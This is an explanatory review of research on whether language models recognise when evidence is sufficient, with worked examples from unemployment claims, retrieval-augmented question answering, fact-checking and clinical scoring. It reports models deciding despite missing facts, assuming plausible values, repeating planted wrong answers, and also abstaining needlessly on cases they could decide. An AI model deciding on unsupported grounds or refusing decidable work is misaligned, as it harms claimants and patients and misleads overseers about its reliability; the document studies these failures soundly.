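# Can language models judge whether they have enough evidence? Self-assessment and enforced checklists

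## What it means for evidence to be sufficient

Evidence is sufficient when it is enough to justify a conclusion, whether or not that conclusion turns out to be true. Officials who decide benefit claims, doctors who make diagnoses and analysts who sort security reports all have to judge whether they have enough evidence before they decide anything else. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help with some of this work. Colorado, for example, has piloted AI tools for the staff who decide unemployment claims, according to *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study carried out with the state's labour department.

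In one case, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, citing budget constraints. She quits on May 15, within a week of the cut taking effect. The prevailing local rate for the job is $32 to $38. Under the state's guidance, she is eligible for benefits only if the cut was unreasonable and she objected to it and did not accept the new terms. Her file has no record of whether she objected.

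There is no record that the worker objected to the pay cut, so an adjudicator (the official who decides the claim) who follows the guidance would ask her before ruling either way. It is easy to write a confident answer without asking, because the other facts are decent reasons to expect that she will win. A 29% cut, to a rate $7 below the bottom of the local range, looks unreasonable, and leaving within a week suggests that she did not accept it.

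### Relevant, sufficient, correct, confident

People easily confuse whether the material is relevant, whether it is sufficient, whether the answer is correct, and whether the model is confident. Sufficient material must include relevant material, but otherwise any of these can be true without the others.

Material is relevant when it bears on the question, but relevant material can still be insufficient. The wage figures and the employer's explanation both bear on her claim, yet the file could hold forty more pages like them and still not address the objection. This difference is important for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way of giving a model material that it did not learn in training. Software searches a document collection for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. The search ranks passages by how well they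 match and has no signal for an absent answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks a page. A search by meaning returns its best few passages regardless. The paper gives the example of a question about when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names him as Bong Joon-ho, and another mentions an award that the film won in 2019. Both are on topic, but neither contains his birth year.

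Chen and colleagues also tested how well a topical match indicates sufficiency. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, they counted how many of a question's words appear in the passage. That count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.573 when separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones that people had written about the same passage.

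In the pay-cut case, RAG would fetch the statute and the agency's guide, and a model could learn from them that an objection matters. But no collection of statutes would show whether this woman objected. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) distinguishes a model that fails to use its context from a context that is insufficient. A better model may fix the first problem, but only more facts will fix the second.

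*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency for question answering. A question Q with context C has sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that he took the train from Paris to Marseille. Contradictory context also counts as insufficient.

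That definition doesn't require the conclusion to be true, so sufficient material can support a wrong one. For example, if the employer falsely claims in the letter that the worker agreed to the cut, and nothing else in her file contradicts this, the file justifies a denial even though the denial is wrong.

Models often answer correctly without sufficient evidence. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered correctly on 35–62% of questions whose context was insufficient. They attributed most of these correct answers to knowledge from training, but some remained after they excluded questions the models could answer without any passages. Some are lucky guesses, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. A few will also be labelling errors, because a model judged which contexts were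 sufficient, and it had matched human labels on 93% of a 115-item test. Eligibility for benefits is more or less a yes-or-no question, so a model that doesn't know whether she objected will still often be right about it.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) study the same problem with video in *EvOrderBench*. They gave image-reading models a few frames from a recording and asked which of two actions happened first. In one example, the early frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, the late frames show the lamp on and the notebook open, and no frame in between shows which changed first. The only supported answer is "unclear". Openly downloadable models often named an order anyway, and their answers on such inputs matched the true order more often than chance, so a forced-choice test would have counted those guesses as skill.

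Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, whether the model states it or researchers compute it from the model's outputs. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Because calibration is a property of a set of answers, it doesn't establish whether the evidence in any one file is sufficient.

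Suppose a system knows only that 90% of benefits claims of a certain kind end in a justified denial. It denies every such claim with 90% confidence. Over a thousand claims it is right nine hundred times, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it has not checked whether any of the claimants objected, and a hundred of them lose benefits that the law owed them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) borrows a term from clinical medicine for this shortfall, the "inference gap", which is the distance between what a clinician knows at the point of care and the evidence needed to make a decision about the individual patient. Afane and colleagues describe their problem as upstream of calibration. Sufficiency concerns whether a model has enough information to answer at all, while calibration concerns how sure it should be given the information it has.

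The distinction between having enough evidence and being confident matters more in adjudication than in quiz questions. For quiz questions, it is nearly right to treat "insufficient" as "not sure enough" and to act whenever a well-calibrated probability is high enough. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency signal with the model's confidence, because making the model abstain every time its context fell short would have lost many correct answers. For adjudication, Afane and colleagues treat deferral as a procedural requirement: when facts are missing, the office has to find them, even if it could make a good guess. Identifying the missing fact is also more practical, because an adjudicator who reads "no record of an objection" knows exactly what to ask, which she couldn't learn from a figure of 90%.

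### Sufficiency as an empty set of gaps

Afane and colleagues turn this into a definition that someone can check item by item. Let R be the set of requirements that the law and the guidance attach to a decision, and let F be the facts stated in the file. The gaps G are the requirements that the stated facts do not meet:

G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}

The evidence is sufficient when G is empty, and the formula doesn't refer to the model. Chen and colleagues make the same point about retrieved passages, whose sufficiency depends on the question and the evidence, not on which model reads them. If a model happens to remember the answer, the evidence in the file stays the same.

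For the pay cut, R contains "the reduction was unreasonable" and "she objected and did not accept the new terms". The objection is clearly a gap, and the reasonableness of the cut probably is too. The Colorado statute, as reproduced on the legal website CounselStack, requires the agency to consider whether the cut applied to all similar workers or to her alone, the general economic conditions in the state, the employer's finances, and whether other workers in similar jobs agreed to the reduction. Of these, her file covers only the employer's finances, and it mentions only budget constraints. Afane and colleagues count a missing factor as a gap if a statute requires it, so by their rule a note saying that she objected would not complete the file.

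Read literally, the formula is flawed because it doesn't distinguish a requirement that the file leaves open from one that the file shows has failed. Only an open requirement is a reason to wait. If the file held a signed letter in which she accepted $25 an hour, the requirement to object and refuse would fail, and the adjudicator could reject this ground for benefits without looking into the state economy. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), a paper on agents that check records against an organisation's rules, includes this distinction in its notation. Its ledger marks each condition as unknown, established true or established false. The requirements that the ledger has not yet established are called the "residual", and the system stops pursuing a combination of requirements once one of them turns out false.

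Their notation also defines sufficiency relative to a particular conclusion. The worker's file is enough to conclude that she quit and that her pay had fallen, but not that she is eligible. A conclusion may also have more than one list of sufficient evidence, since an organisation may accept different combinations for the same result.

An empty G is only as reliable as the list R. The objection requirement comes from the agency's guidance as Afane and colleagues present it, and the statute's paragraph on pay cuts does not mention objecting. Colorado's Industrial Claim Appeals Office's *Law Library* (2019) summarises a 1986 ruling on a related issue, *Musgrave v. Eben Ezer Lutheran Institute*. A worker who acquiesces to a substantial change in working conditions may lose her benefits if she later quits over it, but failing to notify the employer of her dissatisfaction does not bar an award.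 The ruling appears under working conditions, not pay, so it does not settle whether a worker must object to a pay cut. It does suggest that two careful readers of Colorado law could write different lists.

### Deciding too early and never deciding

A model that finds a gap in the evidence can abstain, which means declining to answer or decide, as in "Cannot determine." It can also defer, which means passing the case on to a person or for more fact-finding. For example, "Ask the claimant whether she objected to the cut, then decide" is a deferral that gives the office that receives it a next step. An agent, which is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as search and choosing when to finish, might instead close the gap itself by looking through the employer's correspondence.

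An agent can draw a conclusion without enough evidence, or give up when enough evidence is available. Khosravi and Huo illustrate both errors with a company that receives reports of software vulnerabilities. The company accepts a report for investigation if it has a description and either a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory (a published warning) or a link to a published advisory. If an agent finds that the curator's review is missing but accepts the report anyway, its conclusion is unsupported. If it gives up without checking for the link, it may have missed a conclusion that the evidence allows. Khosravi and Huo also count a conclusion as premature when the recorded checks do not complete any accepted combination of evidence, even if the conclusion is true.

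In benefits work, deciding on too little evidence and requesting more than is needed both hurt people. Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud in 2015, and many had lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. Afane and colleagues blame a design that could not recognise when information was insufficient. When an office requests facts it already has, the worker goes without income while waiting. These requests also add to fact-finding, which was the main bottleneck when claims overwhelmed state systems during the pandemic.

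Deferring a decision is still ordinary work for adjudicators. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. High agreement with adjudicators can therefore be misleading, because a program that replied "more facts needed" to every claim would agree with them 87% of the time without reading any of the claims. It would never approve or deny a claim, so its coverage, the share of cases on which a system gives an answer, would be zero. The problem remains in more balanced tests. In the Stanford test set, 56% of the cases lack a critical fact, so the same program would score 56%, slightly more than any of the four commercial systems scored with a plain prompt.

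A model's score on insufficient cases alone is very weak evidence of its judgement. In Feng and colleagues' video test, a model that always answers "unclear" scores 100% on the insufficient inputs. They therefore group inputs from the same recording and give joint credit only when a model gets the related ones right together, by naming the order where the frames establish it and withholding an answer where they do not.

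### Recognising a gap, acting on it, reporting uncertainty

Handling the pay-cut file well takes three separate abilities. The model has to recognise that the objection is missing, hold back or ask for that reason, and give accurate probabilities if it reports any.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that a model that cannot tell what information is missing will not ask for it, order a test for it or design an experiment to obtain it. But a model may also detect that a question lacks essential information, keep reasoning and give a definite answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) examines this problem in models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Plain reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the desired outputs, increased both detection and abstention but left a clear gap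 between them.

A model can also fail to hold back because of its instructions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the question parts that its reference material did not cover. Adding one sentence telling it to stay within the material brought the rate to zero, so the 71% reflects the model's default behavior rather than an inability to hold back.

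Reporting uncertainty accurately is another separate ability. The system that denies every claim with 90% confidence reports its uncertainty accurately without recognizing any gaps in the evidence. Another model might notice that the file has no record of an objection, deny the claim anyway, and report 95% confidence in the denial without any basis for that number.

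## What models do when the evidence is incomplete

Researchers can count how often a model answers more easily than they can observe whether it has recognised a gap in the evidence. Much of the current work uses the same approach as Joren and colleagues (2024), who sorted questions by whether the supplied passages were sufficient and recorded how often each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained.

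### Passages make models abstain less

The models in that study abstained less once they had passages to read. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without passages and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because retrieval is meant to supply the information a model needs to answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and 77.4% of those questions came with sufficient passages, so a model should be able to answer most of them.

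Chen and colleagues, among others, quote a rise in wrong answers from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan, who co-wrote the original paper, attribute that rise to Gemma in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025). The version tested was Gemma 2 27B, an openly downloadable model from 2024 and the smallest in the main comparison, so the figure does not describe Gemini, GPT-4o or Claude. The 10.2% also covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those with insufficient passages, and those questions may be harder.

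The same model did much better on the 115 questions whose contexts people had labelled by hand. It answered 34.6% of the insufficient cases wrongly, compared with 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 15.4% for GPT-4o. The five models in that comparison abstained on between 50% and 73% of these cases. There were only 52 insufficient cases, so each answer moves a rate by about two points, but that doesn't come close to explaining the gap between 34.6% and 66.1%. The rate of wrong answers depends heavily on which questions and passages the researchers choose.

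### How researchers build an insufficient case

Most tests start with a question and passages sufficient to answer it, then alter the question or the passages so that the answer is missing. Chen and colleagues describe three ways to do this. If the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, a researcher can delete the passage that gives his birth year, replace it with the passage about the film's award, or keep the passages and ask where he was born instead.

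Each method can leave a surface cue that predicts whether the evidence is sufficient. The paper scores a cue by how often it ranks the sufficient version of a case above the insufficient one, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting a passage shortens the evidence, and on the IIRC dataset the number of passages alone scored 0.891. Chen and colleagues therefore took their deletion cases from NeoQA, a dataset of invented news. Because its evidence sets range from 1 to 120 passages, the number of passages scored only 0.563 there.

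Substitution keeps the number of passages fixed, but the replacement passage usually shares fewer words with the question. On HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from two Wikipedia passages, a measure of how well the passages covered the question's rarer words scored 0.941. Adding the same twenty passages to both versions lowered that score to 0.510. Even then, a classifier given only the passages scored 0.743, so the substitutes still differed detectably from the originals.

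When a question is swapped for an unrelated one, a model that abstains may only be responding to the change of subject. Unrelated questions share few words with the passage, so word overlap alone identified them almost perfectly on SQuAD 2.0, but it did little better than chance on questions written about the passage.

A different problem is that a model may be able to answer from memory without the missing passage. *Knowing What's Missing* therefore removes every question that GPT-4o could answer with no passages. That cut HotpotQA from 7,405 questions to 2,291, and a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 12,576 to 5,672. Without such a filter, a test on Wikipedia questions measures recall as well as judgement about the evidence.

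### Models told to reply "unanswerable"

Chen and colleagues gave twelve openly downloadable models 300 cases with sufficient evidence and 300 with insufficient evidence, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% (Microsoft's Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2-135M, a tiny model) of the insufficient cases. They also refused to answer up to 29.7% of the sufficient cases.

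Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered fewer of the insufficient cases than the larger Qwen3-32B (40.7% against 48.7%), but it also refused more of the sufficient ones (27.0% against 11.7%). A better measure than either rate alone is a model's refusal rate on insufficient cases minus its refusal rate on sufficient ones. For Qwen3, that difference grows from about 17 percentage points in the smallest version to 40 in the largest, so size did help within this family. None of the twelve models has more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

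In *AbstentionBench*, however, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets and concluded that scaling up does little to improve abstention. Their questions cover false premises, outdated information and matters of opinion as well as missing evidence, so a larger model could get better at spotting a missing fact without improving on all of them.

A third study finds almost the opposite of the twelve-model test. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, with every supporting passage removed. When told to abstain if the context fell short, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Models of about the same size in the twelve-model test answered around 60% or more.

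Much of this is probably due to how the cases were built. Setiawan kept only passages that were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. Chen and colleagues often kept part of the real evidence, or used questions written to look answerable from the passage. Setiawan's models also had to fill in a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain", so they had to make that choice every time. Neither study varied these things one at a time, so this explanation is a guess, though a fact-checking study gives it some support.

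### Near misses

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model check 293 claims against stored evidence. The model could return "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". The correct verdict was "not enough information" for 65 claims taken from Wikipedia-based tests.

With small stores of evidence that annotators had selected, the system got 49 of those 65 claims right. It made 15 of its 16 errors on the 26 claims for which the store held sentences about a closely related claim. It made the other error on the 39 claims for which the store held nothing on the subject.

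The researchers then replaced the small stores with a full copy of Wikipedia, about 20.8 million passages. With the same model and the same 65 claims, the system got only 14 right, and 48 of its 51 errors were definite verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". A few of those verdicts may be defensible, since Wikipedia could contain a relevant sentence that the annotators never marked, but the drop is still very large.

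The pay-cut file is also a near miss. A model that reliably abstains when a file is empty or off-topic may still fail to abstain on this one.

### Misleading evidence

Setiawan also tested what happens when a passage contains a wrong answer. Each question appeared with five passages in up to four conditions. All five passages contained the answer in the supportive condition, three did in the degraded condition, and none did in the missing condition. In the misleading condition, one passage had the correct answer replaced by a wrong one of the same type, and the other four contained no answer. For example, when the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the altered passage about the singer Tami Lynn named Anne Archer instead.

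Models that had almost always abstained when the answer was missing now answered 41.6% of the time on average, even when told to abstain. The rate ranged from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. Of the answers, 63% repeated the planted name. Asking the models to first reason about whether the evidence was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

Checking each answer against the model's memory worked better. The model answered a second time without any passages, and abstained if it was fairly confident in the new answer and that answer disagreed with the first. This cut answering under misleading evidence to 13.3%, but with good passages it made the model abstain on about half of the questions it had been getting right. A variant that used a separate program to look for contradictions between the answer from memory and the passages did about as well under misleading evidence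 (14.0%), and lost only 31% of the questions the model had been getting right with good passages.

Setiawan counts any answer in the misleading condition as a failure, which is harsh. By Joren and colleagues' definition, the altered context is sufficient because it supports a plausible answer. A careful person who had only those five passages would probably name Anne Archer too. From memory alone, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so they had little besides the passages to rely on. The result is better understood as a limit on what judging sufficiency can achieve, as with the employer's false letter in the pay-cut case.

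### Abstaining with the evidence in hand

Models also abstain when they could decide, and a system's overall accuracy doesn't show why. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence through retrieval, the decision whether to search again, the model's verdict, and coded rules that could overturn it.

With the small stores, the system returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the model already had the complete reference evidence, so more searching would not have helped. The more elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain.

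In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself abstained. It often required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For instance, when *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* was described as science fiction, the model did not accept this as proof that the film isn't horror. That seems reasonable, since a film can be both. In other cases, it didn't take a simple step, such as dividing two stated counts to check a percentage.

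In the other 18 cases, the model reached a definite verdict and the rules replaced it. Some replacements caught real inconsistencies. On a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch but could only change the verdict to "not enough information". Other replacements were mistakes. One rule required an extra review whenever a claim reported what someone had said, and "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the rule treated "states" as a verb. On real-world claims from the web, the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

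These results come from one small model, tested on claims the researchers had also used during development. In a separate comparison, ten models that read identical evidence also abstained on 8% to 38% of the claims with a definite label. The researchers did not check whether that evidence was complete, so some of those abstentions may be correct.

### Deciding despite a gap

A case can sometimes be decided even when a fact is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with medical scoring systems, where the right response follows from arithmetic. The CHADS₂ score estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

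If a patient has had a stroke and nobody has recorded whether she has diabetes, the missing fact can't change the result, because she already has two points. But a 60-year-old man with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no previous stroke scores either 1 or 2 depending on whether he has diabetes, so his case can't be decided without asking.

Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and let T be the threshold. The case is decidable if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and undecidable otherwise. This test is better than listing every requirement that the file doesn't address, because it ignores missing facts that cannot affect the conclusion.

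The benchmark has 94 cases built on 16 scoring systems. Each model judged only cases from systems it had first explained correctly, so its errors should not come from ignorance of the rules. It could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". With complete information, all eight models were right at least 93% of the time. The table shows the share of correct responses for five of them when facts were missing, under two prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a judgement, while the cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

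| Model | Decidable, plain | Undecidable, plain | Decidable, cautious | Undecidable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 11% | 85% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 57% | 93% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 57% | 86% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 64% | 62% | 86% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised only about 11% of the undecidable cases. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised that to 57%, and encouraging the model to abstain as well did not raise it further. Each percentage is based on roughly thirty cases or fewer, so small differences between models mean little. The three leading commercial models in the table are no longer the latest versions.

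Watanabe and colleagues found that models and prompts that did better on undecidable cases tended to do worse on decidable ones (a rank correlation of −0.45). They conclude that reducing premature judgements inevitably increases unnecessary abstention, but "inevitably" is too strong. Although Llama 4 Maverick showed this trade-off, the cautious prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on undecidable cases from 43% to 67%, and the model still got every decidable case right.

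### Why models answer anyway

One explanation is that models answer from what they learned in training. The filtering of HotpotQA shows that this happens with questions about public facts. But it can't be the whole explanation. Joren and colleagues still found correct answers on insufficient contexts after they removed the questions that models could answer unaided, and Setiawan's models mostly repeated names planted in the passages.

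Memory explains even less about decisions on individual people. A physician invented the patients in ClinDet-Bench, so no model could have remembered whether one of them had diabetes. When asked to reason step by step, models made 125 errors. In 102 of these, they assumed a plausible value for a missing fact and then decided as if it were known. They probably based the value on general knowledge about patients. In the pay-cut case, a model making the same mistake would conclude that the worker objected because workers who quit within a week usually did.

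Prompt wording is another explanation, and the easiest to test, because a researcher can change it and leave everything else alone. In one small pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped making unsupported claims after one sentence was added to its prompt. In Setiawan's test, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of one set of questions with the evidence missing when its prompt didn't mention abstaining, and 1.0% when it did. But the instruction also reduced the share of questions the three models answered when the passages were fully supportive, from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct. Even with an explicit instruction to abstain, every model in the twelve-model test answered at least 40% of the insufficient cases.

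Training may also teach models to answer rather than abstain. Joren and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model, which had abstained on 11.8% of questions from a dataset called MuSiQue. After further training on 2,000 questions that all had answers, it never abstained. They then replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", choosing questions with insufficient passages. The model retrained on this data abstained on 2.2% of questions, still less than before any further training. They warn that results varied a lot between saved versions of the model, so the exact figures are unreliable, but abstention also fell to zero on a second dataset, HotpotQA.

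Kirichenko and colleagues found a related effect in larger systems. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through problems in steps, reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. This is compatible with GPT-5.2's gain from reasoning step by step, because fine-tuning changes the model and a prompt that asks for reasoning does not. Tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer would also push training toward answering instead of abstaining.

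Joren and colleagues also suggest that any passage at all may make a model more confident and so more willing to answer. The errors on near misses are consistent with this, but they could also occur if the model is no more confident and mistakes a related fact for the one it needs.

It is also unclear whether models that answer have noticed that evidence is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. The errors in ClinDet-Bench look different. The models filled in a missing fact without checking whether another value would change the result, and asking them afterwards to judge their own responses did not make them better at spotting undecidable cases.

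## Asking a model directly whether the evidence suffices

Researchers can test whether a model notices missing evidence by giving it a question and some evidence, and asking only whether the evidence is enough. Models do noticeably better at this than their answers would suggest.

### A rater that never answers the question

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a separate rater to sort about 1,450 questions by whether their passages were sufficient. It was given each question and its passages, but not the correct answer or any model's response. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that someone would have to settle first, including any arithmetic and any assumptions hidden in the wording. It then answered each of these, explained its conclusion, and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. The prompt included one worked example.

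The rater agreed with human labels on 93% of the 115 test items. Of its eight mistakes, four were insufficient contexts that it passed and four were sufficient ones that it rejected. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, it scored 87.0%. The researchers had made the cases difficult on purpose, often with passages that named the right person or thing but didn't answer the question. A simple search of the passages for the correct answer's text, which requires knowing the answer in advance, scored 80.9%.

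The same model did much worse when it had to answer these questions, giving wrong answers in 21 of the 52 insufficient cases. As a rater, it labelled only about four of the insufficient contexts as sufficient, so it must have correctly rejected the context for most of the 21 questions it got wrong. This is good evidence that a model can often recognise a gap that it ignores when answering. However, the rater also had a worked example and detailed instructions, while the answering prompt asked only for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from the extra guidance.

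### A newer model on harder pairs

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues gave the same rating prompt to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which they describe as a frontier model. Using pairs of sufficient and insufficient cases from six datasets, they measured how often the model rated the sufficient case higher, as they had done for surface cues. Equal ratings count as half, and chance is 0.5. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an openly downloadable model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.540 with the same prompt. RINSE, a scorer they built for this task, scored 0.837.

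When a rater only outputs yes or no, this score equals the average of its accuracy on the sufficient and insufficient sides of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna's 0.784 therefore amounts to about 78%, compared with 93% for a model from 2024 on the 115 hand-labelled cases. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at the task. The pairs are probably harder, and most of their labels come from how each dataset was built, not from a person reading the passages. Chen and colleagues also cut every passage at 1,600 characters before sending it to GPT-6 Luna, which may have removed the answer from some cases labelled sufficient. GPT-6 Luna's scores ranged from 0.676 on NeoQA, which uses invented news stories, to 0.864 on questions about new Wikipedia articles.

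Yes-or-no ratings also can't show that one case is slightly better supported than another. GPT-6 Luna gave both cases the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Even at 26%, ties lowered the score by 0.13 out of a possible 1, so they explain at least 60% of the model's average shortfall. A graded rating might have put many of those pairs in the right order. RINSE outputs a graded score, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

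The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score depended heavily on how the researchers extracted its judgement. It scored 0.540 when it wrote out a verdict, and 0.664 when they shortened the prompt and instead compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. It scored 0.744 when they used a signal from its internal state, which they found by using labelled examples, not just by improving the question. A small model may therefore have information about whether the evidence is sufficient even when its written verdicts are poor.

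### RINSE's three signals

RINSE combines that internal signal with two others, because passages can fall short in different ways.

The coverage signal checks whether the passages address every part of the question. It splits the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the passage that best matches each piece, using shared words and a small model trained to rank passages. For the question about when the director of *Parasite* was born, a passage naming the director and another about the film's award would match most of the question, but neither would match "born" well.

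The answer signal checks whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer. A small model trained to extract answers compares its best candidate phrase with "no answer", and RINSE keeps the largest margin from any passage. This signal is unreliable when the passages contain a different fact of the right type. On NeoQA it scored only 0.508, because the news stories still contained plausible answers after the necessary article was removed.

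The combined-reading signal covers cases where the answer depends on several passages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model processes the question with the five best-matching passages, and RINSE records the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of the input. The researchers had used training examples to calculate the average difference between these states for sufficient and insufficient evidence. RINSE measures how far the new state lies in the direction of that difference, without having the model write anything.

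Each signal tends to rise with the number of passages, so RINSE corrects for that and puts all three on a common scale before adding them:

s = Σ (h − c(n) − μ) / σ

Here h is a signal's raw value, c(n) is the value expected for n passages, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected signal in the training data. The three signals have equal weight. Removing any one of them lowered the average score to between 0.779 and 0.817.

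RINSE beat GPT-6 Luna on five of the six datasets but lost on SQuAD 2.0, scoring 0.684 against 0.799. On passages from two real search systems, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.813 for RINSE and 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna. RINSE also got worse as irrelevant passages accumulated. Adding twenty to both sides of each pair and reordering the passages reduced its average from 0.847 to 0.804. Its clearest advantage is speed, since it takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor and can run before every answer.

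### Scoring the evidence behind a diagnosis

A diagnosis depends on many findings, some more important than others, whereas question answering usually involves looking for a specific fact. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, developed a graded sufficiency score for diagnosis, using a model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, acts as a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and scans, and submits a diagnosis. The researchers then have the same model judge the evidence separately.

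1. Software removes the proposed diagnosis and all the reasoning behind it. It keeps the patient's complaint and history, the examination findings, the laboratory results and the imaging.
2. The model receives only these findings and is asked how sufficient they are to support a diagnosis. It has five ordered options, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient".
3. The model doesn't write a reply. The software reads the raw score that the model assigns to each option, which is the number it would normally convert into a probability.
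4. The software subtracts the model's built-in preference for each option. The researchers measured this by asking the same question with nothing to judge, using an empty text, "N/A" and a blank placeholder, and averaging the raw scores.
5. The software converts the corrected scores into probabilities and takes a weighted average, with the five options worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

If ℓ is the raw score for an option, b is the average raw score on the empty inputs, and w is the option's weight, then

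p_i = exp(ℓ_i − b_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j − b_j)

S = Σ_i w_i p_i

The numbers below are made up to illustrate the calculation and don't come from the study.

| Option | Weight | Raw score | Score on empty inputs | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not sufficient at all) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.392 |
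| 5 (fully sufficient) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.392 |

The weighted average is 0.77. Without the subtraction it would be 0.90, because this imaginary model is biased towards the top options even when it is given nothing to judge.

The averaging matters because models asked to write a score tend to repeat a few round numbers. When Qiu and colleagues asked the model to write a probability based on the same findings, it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so they had no clear way to pick out the best-supported half. The weighted average gave a different value for each of the 551 cases in the main test.

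### Where the clinical score worked and where it weakened

Those 551 cases come from real hospital records and cover seven common acute conditions. The model diagnosed 84.03% of them correctly. In the half with the highest sufficiency scores, it was right in 273 of 276 cases (98.91%). When the researchers ranked cases by the probability the model gave to the words of its diagnosis, the top half was 89.82% correct. Repeating the whole consultation five times and ranking by how well the diagnoses agreed also gave 98.91%, but the sufficiency score needed only one consultation and less than 0.3% extra computing time.

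The same 4-billion-parameter model played the doctor, the patient and the rater, and also judged whether each diagnosis was correct. A larger model marked the same 551 cases and agreed on 548, which reduces the concern that the smaller model's marking was unreliable. Qiu and colleagues found no significant difference in any of their thirty paired comparisons between scoring methods after correcting for multiple tests, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

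The score was less useful in the study's other groups of cases.

| Cases | Number | All cases correct | Highest-scoring half correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common acute conditions | 551 | 84.03% | 98.91% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 81.47% | 96.67% |
| Mixed specialties | 274 | 48.18% | 55.47% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 181 | 92.27% | 98.90% |
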